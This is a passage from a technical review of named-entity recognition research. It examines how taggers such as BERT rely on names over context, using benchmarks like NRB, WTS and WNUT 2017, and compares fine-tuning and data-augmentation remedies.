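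All of the names are single capitalised words, which makes their boundaries easy to find. Ghaddar and colleagues set the thresholds to get about 5,000 of the hardest examples. A human checker then removed sentences that had a wrong label or whose nearby words did not reveal the name's type. Only 1.3% were removed, which left 5,275.

A tagger trained on news might fail on these sentences only because they come from an encyclopedia. To test this, Ghaddar and colleagues made a control set called WTS, short for "witness", from 5,192 other Wikipedia sentences with the same names, including one about Obama the president. The Stanford tagger and the context-only tagger had both labelled the name correctly in these sentences, but the context-only tagger preferred the right type by less than 0.1. The name therefore suggests the right type, while the context gives little evidence of it. A tagger that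 used only names would score close to 100 on WTS and close to zero on NRB.

### Results in English

Ghaddar and colleagues trained five taggers on CoNLL-2003. Three are LSTM-CRF taggers that take their word vectors from the pretrained networks Flair, ELMo and BERT. Those vectors reflect the context, but the pretrained networks stay fixed, and only the layers above them are trained on the labelled sentences. The other two are a smaller and a larger BERT, in which fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Both start from SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to fill in runs of several words.

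| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | WTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-base | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The figures are mention-level F1. The five taggers score within 1.1 points of each other on CoNLL-2003, but their scores spread over 48 points on NRB. Flair-LSTM has the highest score on CoNLL-2003 and the lowest on NRB. A tagger that found each name and picked one of the three types at random would score higher on NRB than Flair-LSTM does. In RockNER the ordinary test ranked the taggers correctly, but here the CoNLL-2003 score doesn't show which taggers will follow a misleading name.

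Every tagger found the boundaries of more than 99% of the names in NRB, so almost all of the errors were in the type. This makes the result easier to interpret than BERT's losses on Vietnamese names, which came mostly from missed names.

Training on OntoNotes, which is about four times larger, left BERT-large at 75.4 on NRB and raised Flair-LSTM only to 33.7. Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that neither the amount of data nor the size of the model is the cause. But OntoNotes is also mostly news, so the comparison shows little about the effect of more varied training text.

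They also conclude from the high WTS scores that a change of domain cannot explain the failures on NRB. The scores do rule out the simplest version of that explanation, because a tagger that could not handle Wikipedia's style, or had not learned these names, would have failed on both sets. But a tagger can get the answers on WTS from the names, so the scores don't show whether it can use Wikipedia's contexts. A tagger trained only on Reuters stories may have had little chance to learn what "is a small city in" implies about the word before it. Some of the LSTM taggers' errors could come from such gaps rather than from overriding contextual evidence. This is less likely for BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia. A further control set could separate the two faults by putting names that suggest no type into the contexts of NRB.

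### Seven other languages

To test whether the bias is specific to English, Ghaddar and colleagues translated both sets into other languages with an online translation service. They then translated each sentence back into English and discarded it if the result differed too much from the original. This removed from 19% (Danish) to 53% (Finnish) of the NRB sentences. They trained the taggers on ordinary labelled text in each language.

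| Language | BERT-LSTM, NRB | BERT-base, NRB | BERT-LSTM, WTS | BERT-base, WTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36.4 | 64.0 | 84.2 | 93.3 |
| Spanish | 59.9 | 72.3 | 90.8 | 93.9 |
| Dutch | 45.4 | 56.1 | 85.7 | 92.0 |
| Finnish | 38.9 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 91.9 |
| Danish | 42.6 | 56.6 | 78.1 | 86.2 |
| Croatian | 28.4 | 54.7 | 79.3 | 95.6 |
| Afrikaans | 39.7 | 54.3 | 65.8 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuned BERT beats the LSTM tagger on NRB in every language, but by less than the 37 points in English. The lead is 26 to 28 points in German, Croatian and Finnish, and 11 to 15 in the rest. (The article's text puts Finnish in the lower group, but its own scores give 25.7 points.)

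The control scores are lower than in English, so machine translation or unfamiliar names must account for part of the losses. An LSTM tagger that scores only 65.8 on the easy Afrikaans sentences has problems besides name regularity bias. But BERT-base still has a gap of at least 21 points between the two sets in each language, and in all but Spanish the gap is larger than the 23 points in English. These taggers were also trained on different data and languages than the Stanford tagger that selected the sentences, so the English result is unlikely to be only a quirk of that tagger.

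### Why fine-tuned BERT does better

BERT-LSTM and BERT-base both build on BERT, yet their scores on NRB differ by 37 points. Ghaddar and colleagues considered several explanations. Better word vectors can't be the reason, because BERT-LSTM uses vectors from BERT's last four layers. Size is not enough to explain the gap either. Enlarging the ELMo-LSTM made that model worse, and BERT-base cut down to four layers still scored 52 on NRB, well above any LSTM tagger. BERT's ability to connect distant words also shouldn't matter, since the clues in NRB are close to the name.

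They then fine-tuned BERT models after randomizing all the weights except those in the layer that turns words into vectors. This kept the network's design but erased most of what it had learned in pretraining. The models' NRB scores fell to the level of the LSTM taggers, and their scores on the standard tests fell by 12 to 15 points.

They attribute this to pretraining, in which BERT learned to use context by filling in missing words. The network usually could not see the word it had to predict and had to work it out from the words nearby, which is also what a tagger has to do when a name is misleading. Fine-tuning is brief and makes small changes, so much of this reliance on context remains. An LSTM tagger learns its own layers only from labelled sentences, where the name is nearly always the easier clue.

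The random-weights experiment shows that pretraining matters, but not which part of it does. Random weights remove everything BERT had learned about grammar and names, as well as any learned tendency to use context. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, the source of NRB, so its weights may already have encoded that Obama is also a city. Pretraining the same network on other text, or on a task other than filling in missing words, would help separate these explanations. A learned tendency to use context can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-LSTM takes its vectors from a network with the same pretraining and still scores 38.3.

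Later work on a different kind of model confirms that pretrained networks can use context to tell apart two entities with the same name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) measured how well the vectors inside Llama-2 7B, a model that predicts the next word, separate such entities. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.38 for the input vectors and 0.87 after eight layers. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were mixed together at the input but clearly separate by the eighth layer. However, both Georgias are locations, so this example does not involve a choice between types. Even if a network holds the information, a tagger built on it may not use that information to choose a type.

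### Demonstrations help where the name is enough

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario*, used NRB and WTS to examine a method for training taggers on very few examples. (The first author is not the Zhang who tested prompts with hundreds of examples.) The method attaches a demonstration to every input. For each entity type, the demonstration gives a sentence followed by a statement such as "Obama is PER". With five training examples per type, demonstrations raised the F1 of a BERT tagger on CoNLL-2003 from 28.7 to 46.3.

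Demonstrations raised the score on WTS from 27.0 to 68.1, but on NRB only from 15.8 to 29.4. With ten examples per type, they no longer helped on NRB. With twenty, they lowered the NRB score but still raised the WTS score from 69.8 to 82.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations lead the tagger to use name regularity rather than context.

Their analysis of individual answers fits this. Without demonstrations, the tagger gave "Clinton" no label in "A post office operated at Clinton from 1856 to 1859". With them, it chose person, with a probability of 0.38 against 0.33 for location. When demonstrations changed an answer from no label to person, the new answer was right 95% of the time on WTS and 29% of the time on NRB.

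The same pattern would appear if demonstrations made the tagger use the label "person" more often and WTS contained more persons than NRB. Other results in the study suggest that the tagger was not learning much from the content of the demonstrations. Wrong labels in them made no difference on CoNLL-2003, and demonstrations made of random words still raised the score to 41.3. With so little training, the tagger also missed many of the names, so its low NRB scores reflect missed names as well as wrong types. The study does show that a method can appear to improve a tagger greatly while hardly helping in sentences where context has to overrule the name.

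### How far the NRB scores can be trusted

NRB contains only sentences that the Stanford tagger got wrong with high confidence, so BERT-large's score of 75.6 doesn't mean that it fails in a quarter of all constraining contexts. Selecting sentences this way can also lower the scores of taggers similar to Stanford's more than those of others, so some of BERT's lead over the LSTM taggers may be due to how little BERT has in common with the Stanford tagger.

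The filter is less of a problem here than in RockNER, though, where some sentences left the type open. If the context really settles the type, the filter inflates the error rate, but the model still got the type wrong in each case counted as an error.

A more serious question is whether the context does settle the type. The rule for the context-only tagger is lenient. With three types, a lead of 0.25 can mean a probability of 0.5 for the right type and 0.25 for each of the others, or odds of only 2 to 1. If those odds were accurate, a name that favours another type by 50 to 1 should outweigh the context, and an ideal reader would fail on many NRB sentences. But the model tends to underestimate decisive phrases, as it did with "is located in". The sentences that Ghaddar and colleagues print favour the right type by much more than 2 to 1. In one, Madrid "won her first campaign", and in another,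 Bromwich "made his NRL debut for the Melbourne Storm".

For the other sentences, one has to rely on the human checker, who was also looking for wrong labels and so presumably knew the intended type. People more easily judge a context sufficient when they already know the answer. Showing the sentences to several people with the names hidden, as Agarwal and colleagues did with CoNLL-2003, would give a fairer estimate of the best possible score.

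Ghaddar and colleagues changed how they fine-tuned BERT-large and raised its score on NRB to 89.7, with no loss on CoNLL-2003 and almost none on WTS. The contexts must therefore contain enough information for a score of at least about 90, and the ordinary BERT-large scored at least 14 points lower than it could have. This is the best evidence for the narrower criticism, because it does not depend on the n-gram model or the checker being right about every sentence.

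Studies that did not select sentences because a tagger got them wrong support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Padārtha*, labelled names in the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata* and chose test verses for their rare names. Their fine-tuned models tended to give an ambiguous name its most common type. But two experts agreed on only about 80% of the detailed labels, so the context in some verses may not have settled the type. *Human-Annotated NER Dataset for the Kyrgyz Language* (2025) reports that words whose type depends on context were a main source of a BERT tagger's errors. For example, "British" has one label in "a British newspaper" and another in "a British journalist".

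NRB uses only single-word names. This makes it easier than ordinary text, because a tagger doesn't have to find where a name ends, but also harder, because longer names contain clues to their type. "Kenny Bromwich" is obviously a person, and a reader of the whole article would have seen the full name before reaching "Bromwich" alone, but the taggers processed one sentence at a time. Ghaddar and colleagues suggest a harder version with longer names. NRB also covers only the three most common types, which leaves out films, books, laws and others. Its clues lie within a few words of the name, so a tagger that does well on it could still miss a clue at the other end of the sentence.

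NRB also cannot show how often a name and a decisive context conflict in ordinary text. It contains 1.2% of the roughly 440,000 mentions of the ambiguous names that the Stanford tagger found, but that share reflects the thresholds and the decision to aim for a test set about as large as CoNLL-2003's. If such conflicts are rare in the text that people want to process, a tagger could fail on a quarter of them and lose very little accuracy.

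## Where the reliance comes from and whether training can change it

Training can weaken a tagger's reliance on names, but researchers disagree about where the reliance comes from. When Ghaddar and colleagues changed how they fine-tuned BERT-large, its score rose by 14 points on NRB, a test in which the name suggests one type and the context another. They call the reliance "a modelling issue" because their results barely depended on the training set. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, trace it to datasets in which names are easier to learn from than contexts. Developers should change how they train taggers if the first explanation is right, and the sentences they train them on if the second is.

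### Masking, freezing and noise

Ghaddar and colleagues tried three changes to fine-tuning, none of which needs extra labelled text.

*Masking* adds copies of training sentences in which BERT's reserved symbol for a missing word replaces a name. The label stays the same, so the tagger has to work out the type from the context. One copy is made for each name that has three ordinary words directly before or after it. Such names make up 35% of the names in the CoNLL-2003 training data and 39% in OntoNotes.

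*Freezing* keeps the lower half of BERT's layers, including the layer that turns words into vectors, unchanged after pretraining. This is meant to preserve BERT's ability to predict words from context.

*Adversarial noise* makes the name itself misleading. For each name that meets the three-word condition, a program draws a random number p between 0 and 1 and assigns a noisy type:

noisy type = one of the wrong types, each equally likely, if p ≤ λ

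noisy type = the true type, if p > λ

Ghaddar and colleagues set λ to 0.8, so about four in five of these names get a wrong type, and the program draws new types on every pass through the data. When a name gets a wrong type, the program adds a noise vector to its input. Each combination of a true and a wrong type has its own vector, so three types need six vectors. In their illustration, "New York" is a location but draws the type "person", so the program adds the location-to-person vector to its input.

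These vectors have to learn how to mislead. The network therefore produces two sets of label scores for every word, one for the true label and one for the noisy label. Training minimises the usual loss on the true labels, L_true(θ), together with

L_noisy(θ′) = Σᵢ 1(y′ᵢ ≠ yᵢ) CE(f′ᵢ, y′ᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the true label of word i, y′ᵢ is its noisy label, and f′ᵢ is the second set of scores. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the scores give the noisy label a low probability. 1(y′ᵢ ≠ yᵢ) is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 otherwise, so only misleading names count. θ is the tagger's ordinary weights, while θ′ contains only the noise vectors and the layer that produces the second set of scores. Training adjusts the noise to make New York look like a person and the tagger to label it a location anyway.

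The program adds the location-to-person vector only to locations, so a tagger could get around the noise by learning to recognise the vector and infer the true type from it. This would not help on NRB, which contains no noise vectors, so the higher scores there must have another cause.

| Fine-tuning of BERT-large | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | WTS | Shuffled CoNLL-2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 | 25.5 |
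| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 | not reported |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 | not reported |
| Noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 32.0 |
| Noise and masking | 92.8 | 87.7 | 98.1 | 34.1 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 38.6 |

The figures are F1 scores after training on CoNLL-2003. WTS is the control set, in which the name suggests the right type. In the shuffled test, any name can replace any other, whatever its type.

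Together, the three methods removed more than half of the errors on NRB but less than a fifth of the shortfall on the shuffled test. One would expect this difference if the context in many of the shuffled test's sentences doesn't determine the entity's type, since Ghaddar and colleagues chose NRB's sentences for their informative contexts.

The methods also helped a weaker tagger, the LSTM built on ELMo vectors. Noise and masking raised its NRB score from 31.7 to 45.7, which is 30 points below BERT-large with ordinary fine-tuning. In the seven other languages, all three methods raised the NRB score of BERT-base by 2.8 points (Finnish) to 9.9 points (Afrikaans). Scores on the standard tests fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Ghaddar and colleagues describe these falls as statistically insignificant, but a fall in all seven languages suggests that the methods do slightly lower standard test scores.

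To test whether the retrained BERT-large relies more on context, the researchers counted how many of its attention heads, the parts that weigh words against each other, gave the most weight to the name. Almost all the heads in the last two layers did so in the ordinary model, and fewer did after retraining. This is consistent with the scores, though attention weights are a poor guide to what determines a model's answer.

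### What an unchanged score implies

The ordinary and the retrained BERT-large differ in fewer than 20 decisions on the CoNLL-2003 test set, which contains 5,648 names. A large change in how a tagger handles conflicts between name and context can therefore have almost no effect on its results on the standard benchmark.

This supports critics who say that we can't learn much about a tagger's use of context from a high score. It also shows that a tagger can score well without relying so heavily on names. But the new training didn't raise BERT-large's score on Reuters stories, so the model probably wasn't losing many points there by neglecting context.

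Ordinary fine-tuning does not strike the best balance between names and context, because a tagger retrained to give more weight to context did just as well on ordinary text and much better on NRB. The retrained tagger still used names when it had little else to go on, as an ideal reader would. It scored 97.9 on WTS, where the context gives little information and the name points to the right type.

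The result best fits the narrower criticism, that taggers' only fault is following a misleading name when the context makes the entity type clear. If so, a remedy should change their answers in such sentences and almost nowhere else, and CoNLL-2003 evidently has few such sentences.

### How much a model can learn from names and from contexts

With all three methods, BERT-large scored 89.7 on NRB after training on CoNLL-2003 and 88.8 after training on OntoNotes. Because these scores are close, Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the training set's size, domain and number of entity types do not cause the reliance on names.

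The comparison doesn't rule out the training data as a cause, however. If names are the easier clue in both collections of news, both should give similar results. Masking alone also had different effects with the two, raising the NRB score by 7.3 points with CoNLL-2003 but by only 1.9 with OntoNotes. Because masking changes the training data, its success is some evidence that the data matter.

Ma and colleagues measured how much the training data teach through each kind of evidence. They used *V-information*, where V stands for a family of models, such as all the models that one can get by fine-tuning BERT. The V-information that an input X carries about a label Y is

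I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

with

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf E[ −log₂ f[∅](Y) ]

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[ −log₂ f[X](Y) ]

where f[X](Y) is the probability that model f gives to the right label after receiving X, E is the average over the data, and inf means the lowest value that any model in the family can reach. With the empty input ∅, a model can learn only how common each type is. The difference is the number of bits by which the input reduces the model's uncertainty. It depends on the model family, because a clue that BERT can't use counts for nothing.

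The same idea gives a value for a single mention:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ ( g′[x](y) / g[∅](y) )

where g is a model that received no input in training and g′ one that received the real input. Suppose there are four equally common types, so that g gives each a probability of 1/4. If a name raises the probability of the right type to 1/2, it is worth 1 bit. If it lowers that probability to 1/16, it is worth −2 bits, which means that it misleads.

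Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on names alone and another on sentences in which a single reserved symbol replaced the whole name. Both models only had to choose the name's type. This design avoids two weaknesses of the context-only taggers that Agarwal and colleagues built. Those taggers had access to the rest of a longer name, and they often failed to detect that a hidden word was a name.

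In all six datasets that Ma and colleagues examined, names carried clearly more V-information than contexts, and in most of them names were worth over 1 bit. To compare the two for each mention, they subtracted the context's value from the name's. The probability without input cancels out, which leaves

margin = log₂ ( p_name / p_context )

where p_name and p_context are the probabilities that the two models give to the right type. The table shows the shares that follow from their counts of training mentions.

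| Dataset | Context easier | About equal | Name easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 8% | 68% | 24% |
| ACE2005 | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Bio-NER (biology) | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| Twitter | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| WNUT 2017 (social media) | 26% | 45% | 29% |

"About equal" means a margin of less than half a bit, so neither probability is more than about 1.4 times the other. In "Mr. Apple and I did the other night", the context is easier than the name. The context was worth 1.63 bits and the name −6.62 bits, so the name "Apple" cut the probability of "person" to about a hundredth of what it was without any input. In "America is playing a trick on us he says", the name was informative and the context was misleading.

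The middle column helps show whether names are the only good evidence in most sentences. In the "about equal" group of CoNLL-2003, names gave 1.90 bits of information on average, close to the maximum possible with four types, so the contexts must have been nearly as informative. By this measure, BERT can usually tell the type from context alone for about three quarters of mentions, while the human study suggested that people can label only about half of the name words this way.

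That counts against the argument for relying on names, which depends on neutral contexts being common. But the context-only model had the name's position and the other names in the sentence as input, and it had learned from Reuters stories how Reuters lays out a football table. Its success shows how much context helps a tagger when the text is the same kind it was trained on. A reader who doesn't know Reuters' conventions could infer less from the same context.

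### Which examples teach a tagger to use context

Ma and colleagues then tested what BERT learns from each group. They trained it on 1,000 random examples from CoNLL-2003, and then on the same examples plus 1,000 from one of the groups. They used the standard test and two others, one that replaces the original names with unseen names of the same type and one that replaces them with names of a different type.

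| Training examples | Standard test | Unseen names, same type | Names of another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 87.2 | 64.3 | 40.7 |
| plus 1,000 where the name is easier | 87.6 | 63.8 | 40.9 |
| plus 1,000 where they are about equal | 87.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| plus 1,000 where the context is easier | 87.5 | 68.0 | 44.9 |

All three additions had nearly the same small effect on the standard test. Only the examples with an easier context, which make up 8% of the dataset, clearly helped on the other two tests. The contrast was weaker on ACE2005, where the "about equal" examples raised the score on names of another type by 3.0 points and those with an easier context raised it by 3.8.

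This is good evidence that the composition of a dataset affects how much a tagger relies on names. But the CoNLL-2003 result for the "about equal" group partly supports Ghaddar and colleagues too. In that group, name and context predict the type about equally well, yet BERT still seems to have learned mainly from the names, so something about the model or its training must favour them. One plausible reason is that a name is the same few words each time, whereas the clues in a context vary in wording and position. The two diagnoses are therefore compatible, because most sentences let a tagger succeed without context, and ordinary fine-tuning leads it to rely on names, which are easier to learn from.

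Ma and colleagues tried three ways to improve the datasets, first keeping the training set at 1,000 examples and raising the share with an easier context from zero to 90%. As this share rose, the standard score kept falling, while scores on the two altered tests generally rose and then fell. The best balance was at a share of about 10% to 30% for CoNLL-2003 and 20% to 40% for ACE2005.

The second approach made the names less informative by replacing easy ones with hard ones. One version did this only in sentences with informative contexts and added the new sentences to the originals. Another replaced redundant easy names and kept the dataset the same size. The third approach made the contexts more informative by replacing the least informative ones with informative contexts from the rest of the data.

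| Training data for BERT-base | Standard test | Unseen names, same type | Names of another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoNLL-2003 | 91.2 | 70.9 | 44.5 |
| Hard names added in informative contexts | 90.6 | 77.1 | 48.9 |
| Hard names in place of redundant easy ones | 90.4 | 77.3 | 48.1 |
| Informative contexts in place of uninformative ones | 89.7 | 78.4 | 55.7 |

Each alteration affected 40% of the names or contexts. The last row is the most revealing because that change adds no new names to the training data, so its gain of 11 points on names of another type can't come from knowing more names. Knowing those names would hurt performance anyway, since they suggest the wrong type. BERT must therefore have made better use of context.

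The score on the standard test fell by 1.5 points, whereas the methods of Ghaddar and colleagues did not lower BERT-large's score on that test in English. No single alteration was best everywhere. On ACE2005, more informative contexts raised the score on names of another type by only 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for hard names in informative contexts.

Ma and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on a dataset that they had altered using BERT's measurements. Its score on names of another type rose from 50.0 to 59.8, nearly as high as the 61.9 it reached with a dataset based on its own measurements. What makes a context informative is evidently not specific to one model, though BERT and RoBERTa are closely related. All the models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to large language models.

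### More names or more use of context

Many other methods address the same weakness, but most of their evaluations use unseen names of the right type. A tagger can score higher on such a test by learning what names look like, without using context any more than before.

Lin and colleagues, who built RockNER, tried three simple ways of adding altered sentences to the OntoNotes training data. *Switching* replaces each name with another of the same type from a different sentence. *Random letters* replaces every letter of a name with a random one but keeps the capitalization pattern and leaves words like "of" unchanged. *Mixing* joins the start of one sentence, up to and including a name, to the part of another sentence that follows a name of the same type.

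| Training of RoBERTa-CRF | Original test | New names | New contexts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| Switching | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 59.1 |
| Random letters | 92.6 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 60.0 |
| Mixing | 92.0 | 61.1 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

Random letters worked best, which surprised Lin and colleagues. Gibberish can't teach a tagger real names, so the improvement doesn't come from knowing more of them. The researchers suggest that random letters expose the tagger to more patterns of names and also make it rely more on context. The scores don't separate these two effects. Lin and colleagues suspect that mixing failed because many of the joined sentences are ungrammatical.

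The best gain, 2.9 points, is small compared with the 29 points that RoBERTa-CRF lost on new names, and part of it may be an artefact of how Lin and colleagues chose those names. They picked names that the tested taggers mislabelled when given them without context. A retrained tagger makes somewhat different mistakes, so it would do better on some of those names even if it were no better overall.

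*MINER*, the method of Wang and colleagues, also starts from switched names, but uses them in pairs. From "Berlin is wonderful in the winter" it makes "Iceland is wonderful in the winter". Call the two sentences x₁ and x₂, and the tagger's internal representations of the two names z₁ and z₂. The information that z₁ holds about its sentence splits into two parts:

I(x₁; z₁) = I(z₁; x₂) + I(x₁; z₁ | x₂)

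The first part is what z₁ shares with the other sentence, such as the context and whatever the two names have in common. The second is specific to "Berlin". The training loss adds two terms to the usual one:

L = L_base + γ L_gi + β L_si

L_gi rewards the tagger when z₁ is more similar to z₂ than to the representations of names from other sentences. L_si penalises differences between the probability distributions from which the tagger draws z₁ and z₂. Together they encourage the tagger to discard information about which name it was given, but Wang and colleagues deliberately keep the form of a name as useful evidence.

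On CoNLL-2003 with unseen names, MINER raised F1 from 64.4 to 78.0. A tagger trained on switched names without the two extra terms reached 69.6, so the terms contributed more than the additional sentences. On WNUT 2017, a collection of real social media posts in which every test name is unseen, the gain was much smaller, from 51.8 to 54.5.

These tests can't show whether MINER's tagger uses context or has become better at judging names by their form. The comparison by Ma and colleagues is more informative because it includes names of another type, whose form is misleading. On these names, MINER scored 50.0 and ordinary BERT 44.5, which suggests that at least part of the improvement comes from context. Training MINER on the dataset with more informative contexts raised its score to 56.0, hardly more than the score from training on that dataset without MINER.

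In *Mitigating Out-of-Entity Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (2024), Jiang, Luo and colleagues give the tagger a summary of the whole sentence. Their system, S+NER, averages the vectors of all the words and attaches the result to the representation of each possible name. During training, it also moves this average closer to the representation of a true statement, such as "Milan is a location entity", and further from those of false ones, such as "Milan is a person entity". GPT-4 wrote 100 templates for these statements, and the researchers chose ten.

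S+NER scored 58.3 on WNUT 2017 and 83.5 on CoNLL-2003 with unseen names, several points above MINER on both. Jiang and colleagues see this as proof of how important context is, but their own breakdown of the gains supports this less clearly. On WNUT 2017, the sentence average alone added only 1.4 points, and the statements added another 5.1. Both include the name, so the tagger may have learned more about names as well as contexts. The researchers did not test S+NER on names that suggest the wrong type. The scores of S+NER and three other systems also fell as the share of unseen names in a Twitter dataset rose, especially sharply above 80%.

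Another approach alters only the words that influence the tagger most. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, find these words with a measure called integrated gradients:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients estimates each word's influence on the tagger's output by gradually changing the input from a neutral starting point to the real sentence and adding up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way. A program then replaces up to three of the most influential words, swapping names for others of the same class in Wikidata and context words for suggestions from a language model. After training on such sentences, a BERT tagger scored about 8 points higher on similarly altered sentences from CoNLL-2003 and about 18 points higher on those from OntoNotes.

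The same procedure altered the training and test sentences, and the training sentences contained new names from Wikidata. The gains could therefore come from exposure to more names, or to this kind of alteration, as much as from better use of context.

Another of the study's results seems to contradict the critics. When Jin and colleagues first ran the measure on CoNLL-2003, 98.9% of the most influential words were context words, although these make up only 83.2% of all words. They conclude that taggers are strongly biased towards context. But a tagger labels context words too, and the measure may partly capture how those words affect their own labels. The share also fell to 81.3% after the researchers separated the representations of names from those of context words, so it reflects the representation as much as the tagger.

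Even recent language models can still depend on a name's usual type after fine-tuning. The Sanskrit benchmark *Padārtha* has 1,227 test mentions where a name's type is not its most frequent one. The fine-tuned models, including versions of Gemma and Qwen, assigned a wrong type to between 27.4% and 32.6% of these mentions, at least as many as they labelled correctly.

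## Whether the reliance costs accuracy on new text

Replacing the names in a news report is an artificial test, but text also changes naturally as new people and companies enter the news and people leave out capitals online. If taggers rely too much on the names and spellings in their training data, these changes should lower their scores too.

### Seen and unseen names

Augenstein and colleagues compared three taggers with a memorising program and also scored the taggers separately on seen and unseen names. One tagger, Stanford NER, is a CRF that uses hand-designed features such as a word's pattern of capitals and its neighbouring words. Its F1 was 95.1 on seen names and 82.7 on unseen ones in CoNLL-2003, and 95.4 and 70.6 in the newswire part of OntoNotes. In the weblogs of ACE2005, where 85% of the names were unseen, its F1 was 86.1 on seen names and 21.1 on unseen ones. It found only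 13% of the unseen names there and left most of the others unlabelled.

Models don't always do better on names they saw in training. When Augenstein and colleagues trained Stanford NER on OntoNotes newswire and tested it on CoNLL-2003, it scored 54.3 on seen names and 62.5 on unseen ones. They suspect that CoNLL-2003's repetitive contexts helped with the unseen names, since it has many cricket reports full of cricketers' names. The seen names may also have misled the tagger, as city names do when they refer to teams.

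These three taggers use designs from 2005 to 2011. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari, 2020) makes the same comparison with pretrained networks and sorts test names into three groups. An *exact match* appears in the training data with the same spelling, capitalization and type. A *partial match* shares at least one word, not counting words like "of", with a training name of the same type. All other names are *new*.

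One study trained BiLSTM-CRF taggers on CoNLL-2003 with either GloVe vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence, or vectors from ELMo and BERT networks whose weights were kept fixed.

| Test data | | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | Share of names | 52% | 20% | 28% | |
| | GloVe and letters | 95.3 | 85.5 | 83.1 | 89.9 |
| | ELMo | 95.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 91.8 |
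| | BERT | 95.7 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| OntoNotes | Share of names | 42% | 28% | 30% | |
| | GloVe and letters | 93.9 | 73.9 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| | ELMo | 94.3 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 83.4 |
| | BERT | 95.1 | 82.9 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| WNUT 2017 | Share of names | 7% | 14% | 78% | |
| | GloVe and letters | 55.9 | 46.8 | 19.6 | 27.2 |
| | ELMo | 55.8 | 52.7 | 36.5 | 41.0 |
| | BERT | 57.4 | 56.3 | 32.4 | 37.6 |

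The scores are F1, and the entity types in OntoNotes and WNUT 2017 were converted to those of CoNLL-2003. The GloVe tagger also had a small network that built a second vector for each word from its letters.

WNUT 2017, the social media collection whose training data contain none of its test names, comes from a shared task on new and emerging names. Taggers score poorly on it even after training on that data. BERT reached 57.0 and the GloVe tagger 38.0. The GloVe tagger's score was lower than the ELMo tagger's after training only on Reuters news.

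New names score lowest in every row, but that alone doesn't explain why the overall scores fall so far on WNUT 2017. A rough calculation separates the effect of having more new names from everything else. On CoNLL-2003, weighting BERT's three scores by the share of names in each group gives

0.52 × 95.7 + 0.20 × 88.8 + 0.28 × 82.2 = 90.5

which matches its overall score, although F1 scores don't average exactly in general. With the same three scores and the shares from WNUT 2017, the result would be about 84. The larger share of new names therefore accounts for a loss of six or seven points. BERT actually scored 37.6, and the remaining loss of about 46 points comes from lower scores within each group.

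The score on exact matches fell from 95.7 to 57.4, and unfamiliar names can't explain the drop because those names appeared in the training data with the right type. Informal writing, unfamiliar contexts and different labelling rules are more likely causes. They probably affect new names too, but new names in tweets are also more unusual than those in the news. About 20% of the words in WNUT 2017's test names have no GloVe vector, compared with 5% in CoNLL-2003.

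Taillé and colleagues also measured how much taggers gain from context. They replaced the BiLSTM with a simple layer that handles each word separately, and used a version of ELMo's vectors that ignores the sentence. Without the BiLSTM, the tagger scored 92.2 on exact matches and 68.6 on new names in CoNLL-2003. With it, the tagger scored 95.8 and 83.5. Neighbouring words raised the score on new names by about 15 points, roughly four times the gain on exact matches, so the tagger did use context when the name was unfamiliar.

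On WNUT 2017, however, the BiLSTM didn't improve the scores on new names for taggers with ELMo or BERT vectors. The context patterns it had learned from Reuters stories were evidently of little use in tweets. The context-only tagger of Agarwal and colleagues had the same problem, and its score halved on Wikipedia text. The context patterns ELMo had learned in pretraining were more widely useful. Letting its vectors depend on the sentence raised the score on new names in OntoNotes from 66.1 to 72.4.

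### Names with another type in the training data

A name can also occur in the training data with a different type from the one it has in the test data. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, measure this with a coverage ratio:

ρ = Σₖ (share of the name's training mentions with type k) × (share of its test mentions with type k)

In their example, "Chelsea" is a person in 6 of 10 training mentions and 3 of 5 test mentions, and an organisation in the rest, so its ratio is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The ratio is 1 if a name always has the same type, and 0 if the name is absent from the training data or never has the same type there as in the test data.

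| Word vectors | ρ = 1 | ρ between 0.5 and 1 | ρ above 0, up to 0.5 | Seen only with other types | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random at the start | 95.1 | 94.8 | 73.5 | 38.0 | 66.4 |
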